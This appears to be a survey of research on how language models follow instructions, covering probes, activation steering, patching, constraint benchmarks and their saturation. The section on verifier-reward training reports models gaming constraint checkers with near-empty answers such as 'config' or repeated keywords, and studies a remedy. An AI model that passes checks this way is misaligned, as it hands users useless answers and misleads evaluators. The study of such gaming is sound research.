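In *Do LLMs "know" internally when they follow instructions?* (October 2024), Heo, Heinze-Deml and colleagues used probes to predict compliance. They took five types of constraint from IFEval (include a keyword, avoid a keyword, use a keyword a set number of times, leave placeholders, end with a given sentence) and combined each with the same 100 tasks, which GPT-4 had written. IFEval itself pairs each type with different tasks, so a probe trained on it might learn to recognise the tasks. Four small models answered the prompts, and verifiers labelled the answers.

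The team measured the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect probe gets 1. For new tasks, they trained the probes on 70 tasks and tested them on the other 30. For new types, they trained on four types and tested on the fifth. The table gives the results for states at the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything. For new tasks, it also gives the results for states at the end of the answer.

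| Model | New tasks, before the answer | New tasks, after the answer | New constraint types, before the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.52 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.56 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.55 |

The probes generalized to new tasks but barely to new types of constraint. Training on all 25 IFEval types, with 20 tasks each, gave similar results. Heo and colleagues conclude that these models have no "instruction-following" direction that works for every type.

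The probe results also suggest that a model's hidden state before it starts answering may be correlated with whether it will comply. Part of that correlation could come from the type of constraint. Phi-3 Mini met the keyword-count constraint on every task, so a probe that recognised this constraint could predict success without any information about the particular answer. Suppose a model always meets one of five equally common types and meets each of the others half the time. A probe that detected only the type would reach an AUROC of 0.67. It would also fail on a type it had never seen, as these probes did. Scoring the probe separately within each type would remove this effect.

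### Compliance, difficulty or phrasing

To find out what their direction encodes, Heo and colleagues varied how familiar the task was, how difficult the instruction was and how the prompt was phrased. The direction was more closely related to phrasing than to task familiarity or instruction difficulty, which suggests that the probe partly detects prompts that are worded awkwardly for the model being probed. The direction can still be useful as a predictor, because phrasing affects compliance. When Zhan and colleagues reworded a requirement for an exact word count, models met it far less often.

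Later studies have examined more carefully what a probe might be detecting. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), which examines how models represent instructions of different authority, points out that a model that produces two outcomes must encode the difference somewhere, so it is unsurprising that a probe can find it. Its best probe scored 0.97, but surface features of the prompts alone gave about 0.80, so the probe should be judged by that gap of about 17 points rather than by the 47 points above chance. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026), on predicting success before a model answers, includes a comparison probe that receives only the number of words in the prompt. Without such comparisons, a probe that appears to detect one property may be detecting another, as the title of *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) indicates.

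Skill at the task is another possible confound. If a model can't translate into French, a hidden state that predicts its failure may have nothing to do with instructions. *Patches of Nonlinearity* (2026) addresses this by scoring whether the answer is correct separately from whether it is the kind of answer the instruction asked for. On the second score, a wrong city would count as a valid reply to a question about a country's capital.

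### Adding an instruction to the hidden state

A probe shows only that a direction in the hidden states correlates with compliance. To test whether the direction affects behaviour, researchers add a vector along it to the hidden states while the model runs, which is called steering. When Heo and colleagues did this, compliance rose from 57% to 59% in Llama 2 7B and from 61% to 65% in Llama 2 13B. Moving the states in a random direction lowered it to 55% and 54%. The direction therefore has a small influence on compliance.

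Stolfo, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Instruction-Following in Language Models through Activation Steering*, built a separate vector for each instruction. They paired requests such as "List some facts about Lionel Messi" with the same request plus an instruction to answer in JSON. The steering vector is the average difference between the two states at the last token of the prompt:

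v = average over pairs of (state with the instruction − state without it)

For format instructions, the amount the program adds along this direction depends on the new prompt. If prompts with the JSON instruction average 12 and the new prompt is at 4, the program adds 8.

Without any instruction in the prompt, four small models met IFEval's format constraints about 10% of the time by accident. Steering raised this to about 30%. With the instruction in the prompt, they scored between 60% and 90% before steering, and steering clearly helped two of the four.

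Answers got steadily shorter as steering strength increased. Phi-3 wrote a film plot in 324 words without steering, 81 words with a "be brief" vector at a strength of 20, and 23 words at 40. The same vector also helped the model stay within limits of one to five sentences when the prompt stated them. GPT-4o graded the quality of the answers using five yes/no questions it wrote about each request. Steering lowered the scores about as much as adding a written instruction did, though a few steered answers were repetitive or meaningless.

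A vector built from the instruction "make sure this word does not appear" made the forbidden word more likely. The states with and without the instruction differed mainly because only one set of prompts mentioned the word, so the vector captured the mention instead of the ban. Stolfo and colleagues avoided this by building a vector for including the word and subtracting it. The vector for answering in Urdu also favoured the words "Islam" and "Pakistan", so a vector can contain associations with an instruction as well as the instruction itself.

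### Breaking the state into features

A single vector is imprecise partly because a hidden state mixes many things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each state as a much longer list of features, most of them zero, and can rebuild the state from that list. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) describes it as a set of linear probes without known labels, since no one specifies in advance what the features should mean. Researchers infer each feature's meaning afterwards from the texts that activate it.

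He, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used such features in *SAIF* to study instructions to translate, to summarise and to include a keyword. They worded each instruction in six ways across several languages, because vectors from a single wording barely worked when the instruction was rephrased. They then ranked the features by how often, over 800 pairs of prompts, each was on with the instruction and off without it.

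One of the top features for French translation responds to words such as "translated", "Yiddish" and "French". Steering with that feature alone never produced a translation. Steering with fewer than five features had almost no effect, 15 worked best, and performance fell as the number approached 30. He et al. conclude that a model represents an instruction through a set of features rather than a single one.

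With 15 features, GPT-4o-mini judged that the model followed the French instruction fully about 25% of the time and at least partly about 70% of the time. The "partly" category is generous, since one answer in it begins "The French translation government, it is a part of the Spanish", which mentions French but contains almost none. Steering worked best at the last layer, where its partial success rate was 64%, compared with 33% one layer earlier. The last layer feeds directly into the choice of the next word, and the main French feature there raises the probability of words like "France" and "Paris". Some of the effect may therefore be a cruder push towards French-related vocabulary rather than an instruction to translate.

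### RealControlBench: steering without the instruction

These experiments each used their own prompts and scoring. *RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) compared steering methods on the same tasks. In the instruction-following part, the model receives an ordinary question with no constraint, and steering alone has to make the answer meet one. A verifier checks the constraint, and an LLM judge checks that the answer is coherent and addresses the question. The table shows results for Qwen3 8B on 200 questions. The difference vector is built as in Stolfo's method, and the probe vector is the weights of a trained linear probe.

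| Constraint | No steering | Difference vector | Probe vector | Instruction in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All lower case | 0% | 85% | 89.5% | 97.5% |
| Exactly one sentence | 0% | 67% | 71% | 94% |
| No commas | 0% | 29% | 21% | 95% |
| Ends with a question | 16% | 9% | 15% | 94% |
| Ends with "Hope this helps!" | 0% | 0% | 0% | 97.5% |
| Average | 3.2% | 38.0% | 39.3% | 95.6% |

The best steering method averaged 28.0% on Llama 3.1 8B and 34.0% on Gemma 2 9B, against about 90% on each for simply writing the instruction. Cai and colleagues chose the layer and strength for each constraint by the scores on the test questions, which favours steering in this comparison. Even so, every steering method made Qwen3 less likely to end with a question than it was without any intervention.

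Stolfo and colleagues had also found it hard to steer a model towards a set closing sentence. They attributed this to averaging over prompts that each required a different sentence. In RealControlBench the sentence is always the same and the success rate is still zero, so averaging can't be the full explanation. Constant steering at every token may suit a property that holds throughout an answer, such as lower case, better than an action the model must take once at the right moment. But the results on commas are also weak, so this explanation is incomplete too.

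Accurate probes did not guarantee successful steering in a test of a method that steers only selected attention heads, the units within each layer that compute attention. The method trains a probe on each head and picks the 48 heads with the most accurate probes. For the "Hope this helps!" constraint, probes on 650 of Qwen3 8B's 1,152 heads classified all 40 validation examples correctly, but steering the chosen heads produced the sentence 0% of the time.

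The labels probably explain this. Half of the prompts contained the instruction and half did not, so a probe only had to detect whether the instruction was there. For Heo's probes, every prompt contained an instruction and the label was whether the model followed it. This is harder to predict, because a model can represent an instruction well and still not follow it.

### Copying states from a passing run

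Activation patching tests causation more directly. A researcher runs a model twice, once where it follows the instruction and once where it fails, then copies some of the internal values from the successful run into the failed one and lets the model write its answer again. If the new answer follows the instruction, the copied values were enough to change the outcome in that case, though this doesn't prove that the same values usually determine it.

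Senthil Kumar used patching to study why thinking mode helps Qwen3 with planning constraints, such as total length, but hurts it on precision constraints, such as a ban on commas. He took 59 planning and 156 precision constraints that Qwen3 met in one mode but not the other. For each layer in turn, he copied the output of one component, but only for the prompt tokens. The table shows the share of failures that these patches repaired, averaged over layers and the two main kinds of component.

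| Model | Planning | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 23% | 32% |
| Qwen3 4B | 40% | 58% |
| Qwen3 8B | 20% | 38% |
| Qwen3 14B | 14% | 43% |

Senthil Kumar takes the higher rates for precision constraints as a sign that the information needed for them is often already present once the model has read the prompt. He describes the experiment as diagnostic and doesn't claim to have found a mechanism. The two columns also cover different failures, since the planning cases had failed with thinking off and the precision cases with thinking on.

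A more serious problem is that the patch should change almost nothing. Qwen3's prompt might be 50 tokens long with thinking on. Turning thinking off adds a few tokens at the end that hold an empty reasoning block. The patch copies hidden states only for the 50 shared tokens. In a model like Qwen3, a token's hidden state depends only on that token and the ones before it, so those 50 states should be identical in both runs, apart from tiny rounding differences.

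If so, most of the repairs came from something else, probably from generating the answer a second time. Rounding or a difference in software settings can change one token, and everything after it may then differ. This fits the finding that repair rates for patching attention and patching the other main component were within 1.2 points of each other. It also fits the finding that when any patch repaired a failure, about 77% of all the patches tried on that failure did so, as one would expect if the location hardly mattered. Senthil Kumar doesn't report the obvious check, which is to rerun the failing prompts without a patch. Until someone does that, the gap between the columns is better evidence that precision failures are fragile than that their cause lies in the prompt's hidden states.

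### Could a probe replace a check on the answer?

There is little reason to use a probe for verifiable constraints. Heo's probe for Llama 2 13B has an AUROC of 0.83. If 100 of a clinic's 1,000 leaflets broke a keyword rule, and the probe's scores for good and bad leaflets followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that caught 80 of the bad ones would also flag about 275 good ones. A verifier would find all 100 bad leaflets in a fraction of a second, with no false alarms.

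A probe has the advantage of working before the model answers, so a system could reword a prompt the model is likely to fail or send it to a stronger model. But a system can instead let the model answer, check the answer and retry if it fails. Dong and colleagues found that this was enough for a small model to outperform much larger ones.

Probes would be more valuable for constraints without a verifier, such as a reassuring tone. For these, people or an LLM judge must label the training data, so the probe inherits their errors, and Heo's results suggest that each new type of constraint would need its own labels. *Do LLMs Estimate Uncertainty Well in Instruction-Following?* (2025), a follow-up from the same group, found that internal states gave somewhat better estimates of whether a model had complied than other methods did, but were still inadequate in more complex cases. A clinic that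 rents a closed model also cannot read its hidden states. Only the developer could provide the probe's predictions, and users could check them only by looking at the answers.

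## Constraint scores against answer quality and user satisfaction

IFBench does not measure response quality. In an October 2026 audit of the benchmark, Yoon and colleagues found that among leading models, those that meet more constraints tend to give worse answers, so this omission matters.

### Full marks for "No. 0 1 2 3 4"

The team gave frontier models IFBench's requests with and without the added constraints. They used IFBench's verifiers, with loose scoring, to check whether each constrained answer passed. Three judges (GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated how well each answer served the request, from 1 to 10, and the team averaged their ratings.

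Every model answered the requests well without constraints, but answer quality fell for all of them when constraints were added. The models with the highest constraint scores had the largest drops. For example, one prompt required exactly five numbers in the answer. Without that constraint, DeepSeek V4 Pro gave a full explanation that the judges rated 9.33 on average. When the constraint was added, its whole answer was "No. 0 1 2 3 4", which met the constraint but received a quality rating of 2.00.

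The judges rated each answer against the request alone, so an answer that looks strange because it obeys a strange rule loses marks. If a rule makes a good answer impossible, models that follow it score lower on quality than models that ignore it. This could produce the pattern across models even if high-scoring models aren't taking shortcuts. The DeepSeek answer clearly is a shortcut, though, because a full explanation can also contain exactly five numbers.

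### Training on the score

Training experiments give cleaner evidence because they compare a model with its own earlier version. Yoon and colleagues tried verifier-reward training in five settings: Qwen3 1.7B and 4B, each with thinking on and off, and Tulu 3 8B. The average IFBench score rose by 18 points, but quality, as rated by GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 4.5 to 3.0, with a drop in every setting. With thinking off, Qwen3 1.7B's average answer shrank from 485 tokens to 152. Constraints on word use, which had been hardest for the models, showed both the largest gain in passes and the largest loss of quality.

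In one example, a user asked what a piece of Python code does, with the constraint that no word appear more than five times. After training, the model answered only "config". Another user asked for definitions of preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads, with "!?!?" in place of bullet points. The trained model listed the four names after the required marks but didn't define any of them.

Pyatkin and colleagues, who created IFBench, had seen the same thing in their own training run. They report Tulu 3 8B's win rate before and after training. The win rate comes from AlpacaEval, where a judge compares a model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's. The last column shows the win rate with a remedy they tried.

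| Test | Before training | Verifier rewards | Verifier rewards and a reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 81.1% | 92.2% | 86.1% |
| IFBench | 25.2% | 44.6% | 30% |
| AlpacaEval | 33.5% | 21.3% | 31.6% |

The trained model lost little of its knowledge. Its score fell from 84.3% to 83.2% on a set of school maths problems and from 68.7% to 66.4% on a broad knowledge test. The main change was in how it answered open-ended requests.

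An empty answer can be long. One prompt asks what discount would maximise a flower shop's profit and requires at least 972 words, certain keywords and six highlighted sections. The over-trained model only repeated the keywords in bold, again and again.

The remedy also scores each answer with a reward model. An answer that meets at least one constraint gains 1 extra point if the reward model's score is above 7 and loses half a point otherwise. This restored most of the AlpacaEval score but kept only about 5 of the 19 points gained on IFBench.

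Some of the measured loss may reflect judges' preference for longer answers. *LIFEBench* (2025), which tests instructions that set a length, reported a correlation above 0.6 between an answer's length and its judged quality for 10 of 20 models. If judges do favor length, good short answers would lose marks. That doesn't excuse "config", but a fall from 4.5 to 3.0 may overstate the harm to a user who likes brief answers.

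The pattern also appears in released models. OLMo 3, a family of open models, has published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Yoon and colleagues compared three such pairs, and each time the later version met more constraints but gave worse answers. Verifier rewards for constraints were only one part of that training, so other parts may have contributed.

### The missing half of the reward

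Yoon and colleagues trace the problem to what the reward leaves out, using Bayes' rule, which relates the probability of one thing given another to the reverse. A good answer is one that is probable given both the request and the constraint:

p(answer | request, constraint) = p(constraint | answer, request) × p(answer | request) / p(constraint | request)

The denominator doesn't depend on the answer, so the best answer has the highest product of the two terms in the numerator. The first term is the probability that the answer meets the constraint, which a verifier determines. The second is the probability of the answer given the request alone, which verifier-reward training doesn't include. Asked only to explain vaccines, a model would almost never write "Antibodies are your friends, so relax", but the verifier rewards that answer as much as a proper leaflet.

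The team measures the missing term using the model as it was before training. They average the log-likelihood of each token in the answer, given the request alone. An average of −1.2 corresponds to a typical token probability of about 30%, and −5 to less than 1%.

Averaging departs from Bayes' rule, which sums over all tokens. A 200-token leaflet averaging −1.2 has a sum of −240, while an eight-token answer averaging −5 has a sum of −40, so applying the rule literally would score the near-empty answer higher. The Bayes argument therefore explains what is missing from the reward, but only experiments can justify the team's replacement.

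Paying the model directly for a high average fails too. Repetitive text is easy to predict, and when the team tried this on Qwen3 1.7B, its average answer grew to 1,677 tokens full of repeated phrases, and quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91. Their method, CALIF (Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following), instead rewards answers whose likelihood falls within a range set separately for each prompt:

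1. Before training, the model answers the prompt with its constraints. The average log-likelihood of this answer, given the request alone, is the lower bound.
2. The model also answers the request without constraints. The average log-likelihood of that answer is the upper bound.
3. During training, an answer below the range gets the ordinary verifier reward. An answer inside the range gets the verifier reward plus 0.1, provided it meets at least one constraint. An answer above the range gets nothing.

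Suppose the range for the nurse's request runs from −1.5 to −1.0 and the only constraint is to include "antibodies". The figures in this table are invented.

| Answer | Contains "antibodies" | Average log-likelihood | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full explanation | yes | −1.2 | 1.1 |
| Full explanation | no | −1.1 | 0 |
| "Antibodies are your friends, so relax" | yes | −5.0 | 1 |
| One sentence about antibodies, repeated for a page | yes | −0.4 | 0 |

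The friendly six-word answer still scores almost as high as the full explanation. The bonus is small, but when most answers to a prompt pass, it determines which ones the model learns from. The method worked with bonus sizes from 0.001 to 1.

The next table compares the two kinds of training, averaged over the five settings. Its last two rows cover answers that passed after training, split by whether the starting model had passed or failed the same prompt.

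| Measure | Before training | Verifier rewards | CALIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFBench score | 27.0% | 44.9% | 34.6% |
| Quality (1 to 10) | 4.51 | 2.96 | 4.59 |
| Comparisons won against the starting model on three checklist tests | – | 14 of 45 | 40 of 45 |
| Change in quality, passed before and after | – | −1.26 | +0.01 |
| Change in quality, failed before and passed after | – | −2.05 | −0.28 |

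GPT-5.6 Sol also compared the two methods' answers side by side, reading each pair in both orders. CALIF's answer won 1,065 of 1,500 comparisons, lost 222 and tied the rest.

Both bounds help preserve quality. Without the lower one, Qwen3 1.7B met the constraints in 43.0% of IFBench's prompts, but its quality score fell to 2.16. Without the upper one, quality fell to 3.51. Strengthening the penalty for diverging from the starting model is simpler, but a penalty strong enough to keep quality at its original 3.98 raised the constraint score only from 22.2% to 23.0%, compared with 28.8% under CALIF.

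CALIF's advantage over a judge is that it needs no second model during training. Training Tulu 3 8B with a reward from a larger judging model gave slightly better quality than CALIF (5.43 against 5.23) but a lower IFBench score (26.9% against 29.8%).

CALIF loses more than half of the gain in constraint score, but part of that gain came from answers like "config", so the loss is smaller than it looks. The method also uses the starting model's habits as its standard for a good answer, and average quality barely rose above its starting level. It prevents damage to quality, but a model that starts out answering poorly will probably continue to do so.

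### Constraints that spoil any answer

Some constraints make a good answer almost impossible. Pyatkin and colleagues mention a tiramisu recipe in which no word may appear twice, and a one-sentence summary in which each word must start with the next letter of the alphabet. They checked IFBench samples by hand to avoid prompts where a model could satisfy only the request or only the constraint, but a prompt that passes this check can still allow only a mediocre answer.

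This objection applies to the comparison of answers with and without constraints, because part of the drop there comes from following the constraints. It applies much less to the training results. On prompts that a model passed both before and after verifier-reward training, quality fell by 1.26 points. The constraints can't have caused that drop, because the starting model had already met them with better answers.

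The objection is harder to rule out on prompts where training turned a failure into a pass, because there is no earlier passing answer to compare against. The loss on those prompts was 2.05 points with verifier rewards and only 0.28 with CALIF. But the two methods fixed failures on different sets of prompts, and CALIF's may have been easier.

Individual prompts show that an answer can meet some constraints without getting a low score. On the Python question, the starting model and the CALIF version both explained the code without using any word more than five times, and each got a 7. The one-word answer "Config" got a 1. On the music question, the CALIF version defined all four terms after the "!?!?" marks and got a 6, while the bare list got a 1.

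Constraints from ordinary work seem to harm answers less than IFBench's do. *SWE-IF* adds style rules, such as a maximum line length, to programming tasks and runs the code to check that it still works. With five rules in one prompt, the share of working programs fell by about 6% of its original value, averaged over the models, though it rose by 2% for Claude 4 Opus on practical tasks.

### Constraint scores and Arena votes

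All of these quality ratings come from language models. The largest record of what people prefer is the votes on Chatbot Arena. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2025) checked how well automatic tests reproduce the Arena's April 2025 ranking of 23 models, adjusted for style. The table gives each test's rank correlation with the Arena ranking. The last column gives the correlation after averaging the test's ranking with IFEval's.

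| Test | Alone | Combined with IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval, loose scoring | 0.919 | – |
| IFEval, strict scoring | 0.880 | – |
| Arena-Hard prompts, judged by GPT-4o | 0.911 | 0.958 |
| Arena-Hard, standard judge | 0.905 | 0.946 |
| MixEval (questions with known answers) | 0.816 | 0.900 |
| AlpacaEval, corrected for length | 0.746 | 0.925 |

IFEval doesn't measure answer quality, yet its scores agreed with voters' preferences better than those of tests that use a judge to assess quality. The most likely reason is that the models varied widely in ability, from Gemma 2 2B to Gemini 2.0 Flash. Stronger models tend to do better at everything, including pleasing voters and following constraints such as avoiding commas, so almost any test of ability would rank these models roughly correctly.

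IFEval is little help in predicting which of two good models people will prefer. Among the 12 models that voters ranked lowest, the rank correlation between IFEval scores and votes is about 0.83. Among the top 11, it is about 0.34, which could easily be chance with so few models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2.5 72B have almost the same IFEval score (87.2% and 87.3%), but voters ranked them 18th and 51st. Llama 3.3 70B has the highest IFEval score of all but is tied for 37th place in the votes.

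Two smaller comparisons gave similar results. *LIFEBench* compared its length scores for 15 models with their Arena scores on different kinds of prompt. The correlation was highest for hard prompts (0.78) and lowest for creative writing (0.64). With only 15 models, the true correlation for creative writing could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.87, so the difference between the categories means little. Some models are far from the trend. Arena voters preferred DeepSeek-R1 to OpenAI's o3-mini, but DeepSeek-R1 had a length score of 47.7 and o3-mini had 75.4.

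*From Benchmarks to Skills* (2025) reduces many tests to eight underlying skills and compares them with Arena ratings for 13 models. The average of the skills correlates strongly with the ratings (about 0.86), but only some of the skills account for this correlation. Voters reward instruction following, like some of the other skills, only when the prompt calls for it. For example, open questions set no word limit, so being good at keeping to word limits can't win a model votes on them.

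The Arena's separate category for instruction-following prompts should give a closer comparison than the overall ranking. But voters in that category still choose the answer they prefer, and they may forgive a missed word limit if the answer is better written. The category's ranking would therefore show whether people favour a model's answers to demanding prompts, rather than whether those answers followed the instructions.

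The high correlation for IFEval is also consistent with the damage from training on it. Across many models, constraint scores and Arena rankings rise together because general ability raises both. Training one model on the constraint score raises that score without raising general ability. In the Tulu 3 experiment, IFEval rose by 11 points while AlpacaEval fell by 12, so a developer who trained on IFEval to please users would have made the model worse at open-ended requests. The correlation may weaken as more developers train on verifiers. The audit's findings for 2026 models suggest that it already has, although the audit measured quality with judges, not votes.

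### Code instructions and programmers' preferences

In programming, constraints are closer to what people ask for at work, and votes are plentiful. The coding section of the Arena had more than 800,000 of them in September 2025, and *SWE-IF* compares the resulting ratings with test scores for 31 models. The test has 30 instructions that a program can check, mostly rules from a widely used style checker. Each model gets one score for producing working code and another for following a single added instruction. The two are then combined:

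combined score = α × instruction score + (1 − α) × working-code score

The combined score counts only working code at α = 0 and only instruction following at α = 1. On practical programming tasks, it matched the votes best at α = 0.4 by ordinary correlation and at α = 0.7 by rank correlation. Working code alone and instruction following alone both did clearly worse.

The best mixture could not have fit worse than either of its parts alone, because the range of α includes both and the paper picks the best α on the same models it uses to measure the fit. A fair test would choose α on some models and measure the fit on others. Each rating also describes a model as a whole, so the result doesn't show that a voter who saw two particular programs preferred the one that followed the rules.

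The comparison between the parts doesn't have this weakness. On practical tasks, the instruction score's rank correlation with votes was more than 0.1 higher than that of working code. On programming-contest problems, working code clearly predicted votes better. That makes sense, since contest entrants need a right answer, while colleagues also have to read the code. *SWE-IF* notes a similar result from Copilot Arena, where programmers choose between suggested snippets. Model rankings there correlated weakly or even negatively with popular tests of working code.

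These comparisons all rely on votes, which are limited evidence of satisfaction. A voter sees two answers side by side and need not use either. The nurse would learn whether she was satisfied with her leaflet only after printing it, perhaps when parents came back with questions it should have answered. A fuller record would show whether each answer met each constraint and what the user did next, such as keeping the answer, rewriting it or giving up. It would also show which constraints matter, since a user may not notice that an answer is five words over a 200-word limit, but can't use it if a form rejects it.

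### What businesses ask for

A test can also fail to track satisfaction because it uses constraints that real users would never set. Pyatkin and colleagues acknowledge that their constraints may seem contrived, and that many of the constraints people really use have no simple verifier. Zhang, Bei and colleagues (2026) similarly argue in *FIREBENCH* that word counts and required phrases suit a chat assistant, while companies need output that other software can read and procedures that run in a fixed order.

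Their test, published in March 2026, has 2,470 samples in six categories. The table gives the scores of three of the 11 models.

| Category | Samples | Example | DeepSeek V3.1 | GPT-5.1, thinking | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output format | 1,300 | Give reasoning, code and explanation as separate JSON fields | 54.3% | 62.2% | 86.9% |
| Ordered questions | 200 | Ask a customer for 10 to 15 details, one at a time, in order | 65.5% | 53.5% | 76.3% |
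| Ranking | 200 | Sort a sales table and copy out the top rows exactly | 92.5% | 93.0% | 32.5% |
| Overconfidence | 370 | Reply "Skip" if unsure of the answer | 86.0% | 67.7% | 38.6% |
| Required content | 200 | Include one database query labelled "Final SQL" | 84.0% | 86.5% | 94.5% |
| Forbidden content | 200 | Write the query with no comments or explanation | 81.4% | 84.0% | 94.5% |
| Reported overall | 2,470 | | 74.0% | 72.7% | 70.5% |

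The overall score should be the average of the six category scores, but DeepSeek's category scores average 77.3%, not 74.0%. The claim that no model passes 75% is therefore doubtful, although DeepSeek ranks first with either score.

A business would learn more from the category scores than from the total. GPT-4.1 would be a good choice for filling in forms but a bad one for sorting a table or expressing uncertainty. Its lead on required and forbidden content may be inflated, because GPT-4.1 also judged those two categories, and judges tend to score answers from their own model family higher.

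The categories also mix instruction following with other skills. A model that sorts a table wrongly may have understood the instruction, and "reply Skip if unsure" tests whether a model can recognize when it is unsure. InFoBench drew the same criticism for its DNA task. The mixture is easier to defend here, because a company whose report lists the wrong top customers has the same problem whichever skill the model lacked.

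*FIREBENCH* also has some contrived constraints. One requires the final answer in a "boxed" command with square brackets instead of the usual curly ones. GPT-4.1 got the usual form right every time and the altered form 53% of the time. Qwen3 235B without thinking fell from 100% to 73%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models memorise familiar formats, which matches the gap between IFEval and IFBench. The result is somewhat relevant to companies because many have in-house formats that no model has been trained on, though hardly any would ask for square brackets.

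The match to business use rests mostly on the designers' judgment. They base the six categories on common patterns of use and cite OpenAI's announcement of GPT-4.1, but don't report how often companies make each kind of demand. GPT-5 wrote the required and forbidden content. The paper also doesn't compare its scores with ratings from business users. A company could check the match itself by comparing each model's scores with the share of its outputs that staff had to correct.

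## The record of scores from GPT-4 to the models of late 2026

Scores on IFEval and IFBench have risen steeply since 2023, but the size of the rise depends on which scores are compared, because each test gives a model up to four. *ComplexIF* lists all four IFBench scores for seven open models. The same answers from Gemma 4 12B scored 37.0% under strict prompt-level scoring and 47.7% under loose constraint-level scoring. The choice of score can also change which of two models ranks higher. Qwen3.6 27B scored slightly lower than its predecessor, Qwen3.5 27B, on the strict prompt-level rate (43.3% against 44.0%) but slightly higher on the other three.

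The table below therefore contains only prompt-level rates.

| Test | Reported | Model | Score | Scoring | Reasons before answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | November 2023 | GPT-4 | 76.9% | strict | no |
| IFEval | 2025 | Qwen3 32B | 85.0% | strict | yes |
| IFEval | 2025 | Tulu 3 8B after verifier-reward training | 89.7% | strict | no |
| IFEval | 2025 | GPT-5 | 95.9% | strict | yes |
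| IFBench | July 2025 | GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | below 50% | not stated | not stated |
| IFBench | November 2026 | Gemma 4 31B | 51.0% | strict | no |
| IFBench | November 2026 | Gemma 4 31B | 55.0% | loose | no |
| IFBench | November 2026 | MiniMax-M3 | 82.9% | loose | not stated |
| IFBench | November 2026 | Grok 4.20 | 82.9% | loose | yes |
| IFBench | November 2026 | Grok 4.3 | 83.3% | loose | yes, medium setting |

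### IFEval runs out of room

GPT-5 scored 19 points higher than GPT-4. Zhou and colleagues reported GPT-4's score, and Dong and colleagues reported GPT-5's after correcting some faulty prompts. Different groups' scores for the same model can differ by more than half that much. Qwen3 32B with thinking on, for example, scored 85.0% in one group's run and 73.9% in another's. A table assembled from several groups' results therefore shows little more than the direction and rough size of the change.

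GPT-5 scores 95.9% on IFEval, which means it fails about 22 of the 541 prompts. Two models that each pass about 95% can score 2.6 points apart by chance alone if their failures are unrelated, and no future model can beat GPT-5 by more than 4.1 points. A test is saturated when the leading models score too high for it to separate them, and IFEval was saturated by 2025 at the latest. *ComplexIF* says that frontier models score near perfect on tests like IFEval, but GPT-5's score is firmer evidence, because the reports *ComplexIF* cites are on Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 and date from 2024 and early 2025.

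### IFBench stops at 83%

Artificial Analysis counts 294 single-turn questions in IFBench and asks each model every question five times. It uses loose scoring and averages the results over all 1,470 answers. On its *IFBench Benchmark* page, xAI's Grok 4.3 at its medium reasoning setting leads the next two models by 0.4 points, or about six answers.

Pyatkin and colleagues report scores below 50% for leading models in 2025 but don't state whether they are strict or loose. The difference can explain only a small part of the rise, because loose scoring added between 0.7 and 6 points for the seven open models in *ComplexIF*. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was an exception in 2025 and did better than the models that Pyatkin and colleagues had trained on verifiers, the best of which scored about 54%.

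Grok 4.3 and MiniMax-M3 were both available by the middle of June 2026, and no newer model has scored higher on IFBench in at least five months, although Artificial Analysis has kept running the test on new releases. The leaders on IFBench are not the strongest models overall. On its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of many tests, Artificial Analysis (2026) gave MiniMax-M3 44 points in June, compared with 60 for Claude Fable 5, 56 for Claude Opus 4.8 and 55 for GPT-5.5, none of which is among the top three on IFBench.

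Some of the IFBench questions that a model scoring 83% still fails may be nearly impossible to pass. ComplexIF reuses IFBench's checkers and examined them closely. One constraint requires an answer to share a set proportion of its three-character sequences with the request, to within two percentage points, and the result depends mostly on the answer's length. Another checker fails a correct list of sub-bullets if the answer also uses an asterisk for something else, such as bold type. A third constraint requires a 26-sentence story whose sentences begin with the letters A to Z in order. Twelve of the 14 models tested never managed this in 369 attempts within longer conversations, and Gemini 3.1 Pro managed it in four of 31 tasks. If all 58 constraint types are about equally common, these three make up roughly 5% of the test. The highest realistic score is therefore probably below 100%, by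 an unknown margin.

### What leaderboards and developers now report

Artificial Analysis added IFBench to its index in August 2025 and removed it ten months later "due to saturation". In January 2026, VentureBeat's *Artificial Analysis overhauls its AI Intelligence Index* described ranking tests as becoming obsolete almost as quickly as models improve. The next table tracks the parts of the index most directly related to following instructions and policies.

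| Index version | Date | Change by Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | August 2025 | Adds IFBench |
| 3.0 | September 2025 | Adds the phone-company tasks from τ²-Bench |
| 4.1 | June 2026 | Removes IFBench; replaces the phone tasks with τ³-Banking, in which an agent searches about 700 policy documents |
| 4.2 | September 2026 | Adds GDP.pdf, which sets tasks on long professional documents |
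| 4.3 | September 2026 | Replaces τ³-Banking with AutomationBench-AA, in which an agent works across simulated business apps |
| 5.0 | October 2026 | Halves the weight of GDP.pdf to 5%, the same as AutomationBench-AA |

None of the nine tests in the current version, 5.0.1, scores instruction following separately, but some penalise a model for breaking instructions. GDP.pdf has 100 tasks and 1,275 criteria, or about 13 per task, and an answer passes only if it meets every criterion for its task. AutomationBench-AA divides its checks into objectives and guardrails, which are conditions that hold at the start and that the agent must not break. The score for a task is the share of objectives achieved, or zero if the agent breaks any guardrail.

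Suppose an agent has to update three customer records without emailing anyone. Updating two records and sending no email scores 67%. Updating all three but sending one email scores zero, as does doing nothing. This scoring avoids a weakness of counting the criteria met in HANDBOOK.md's tasks, where an idle agent can meet half of them.

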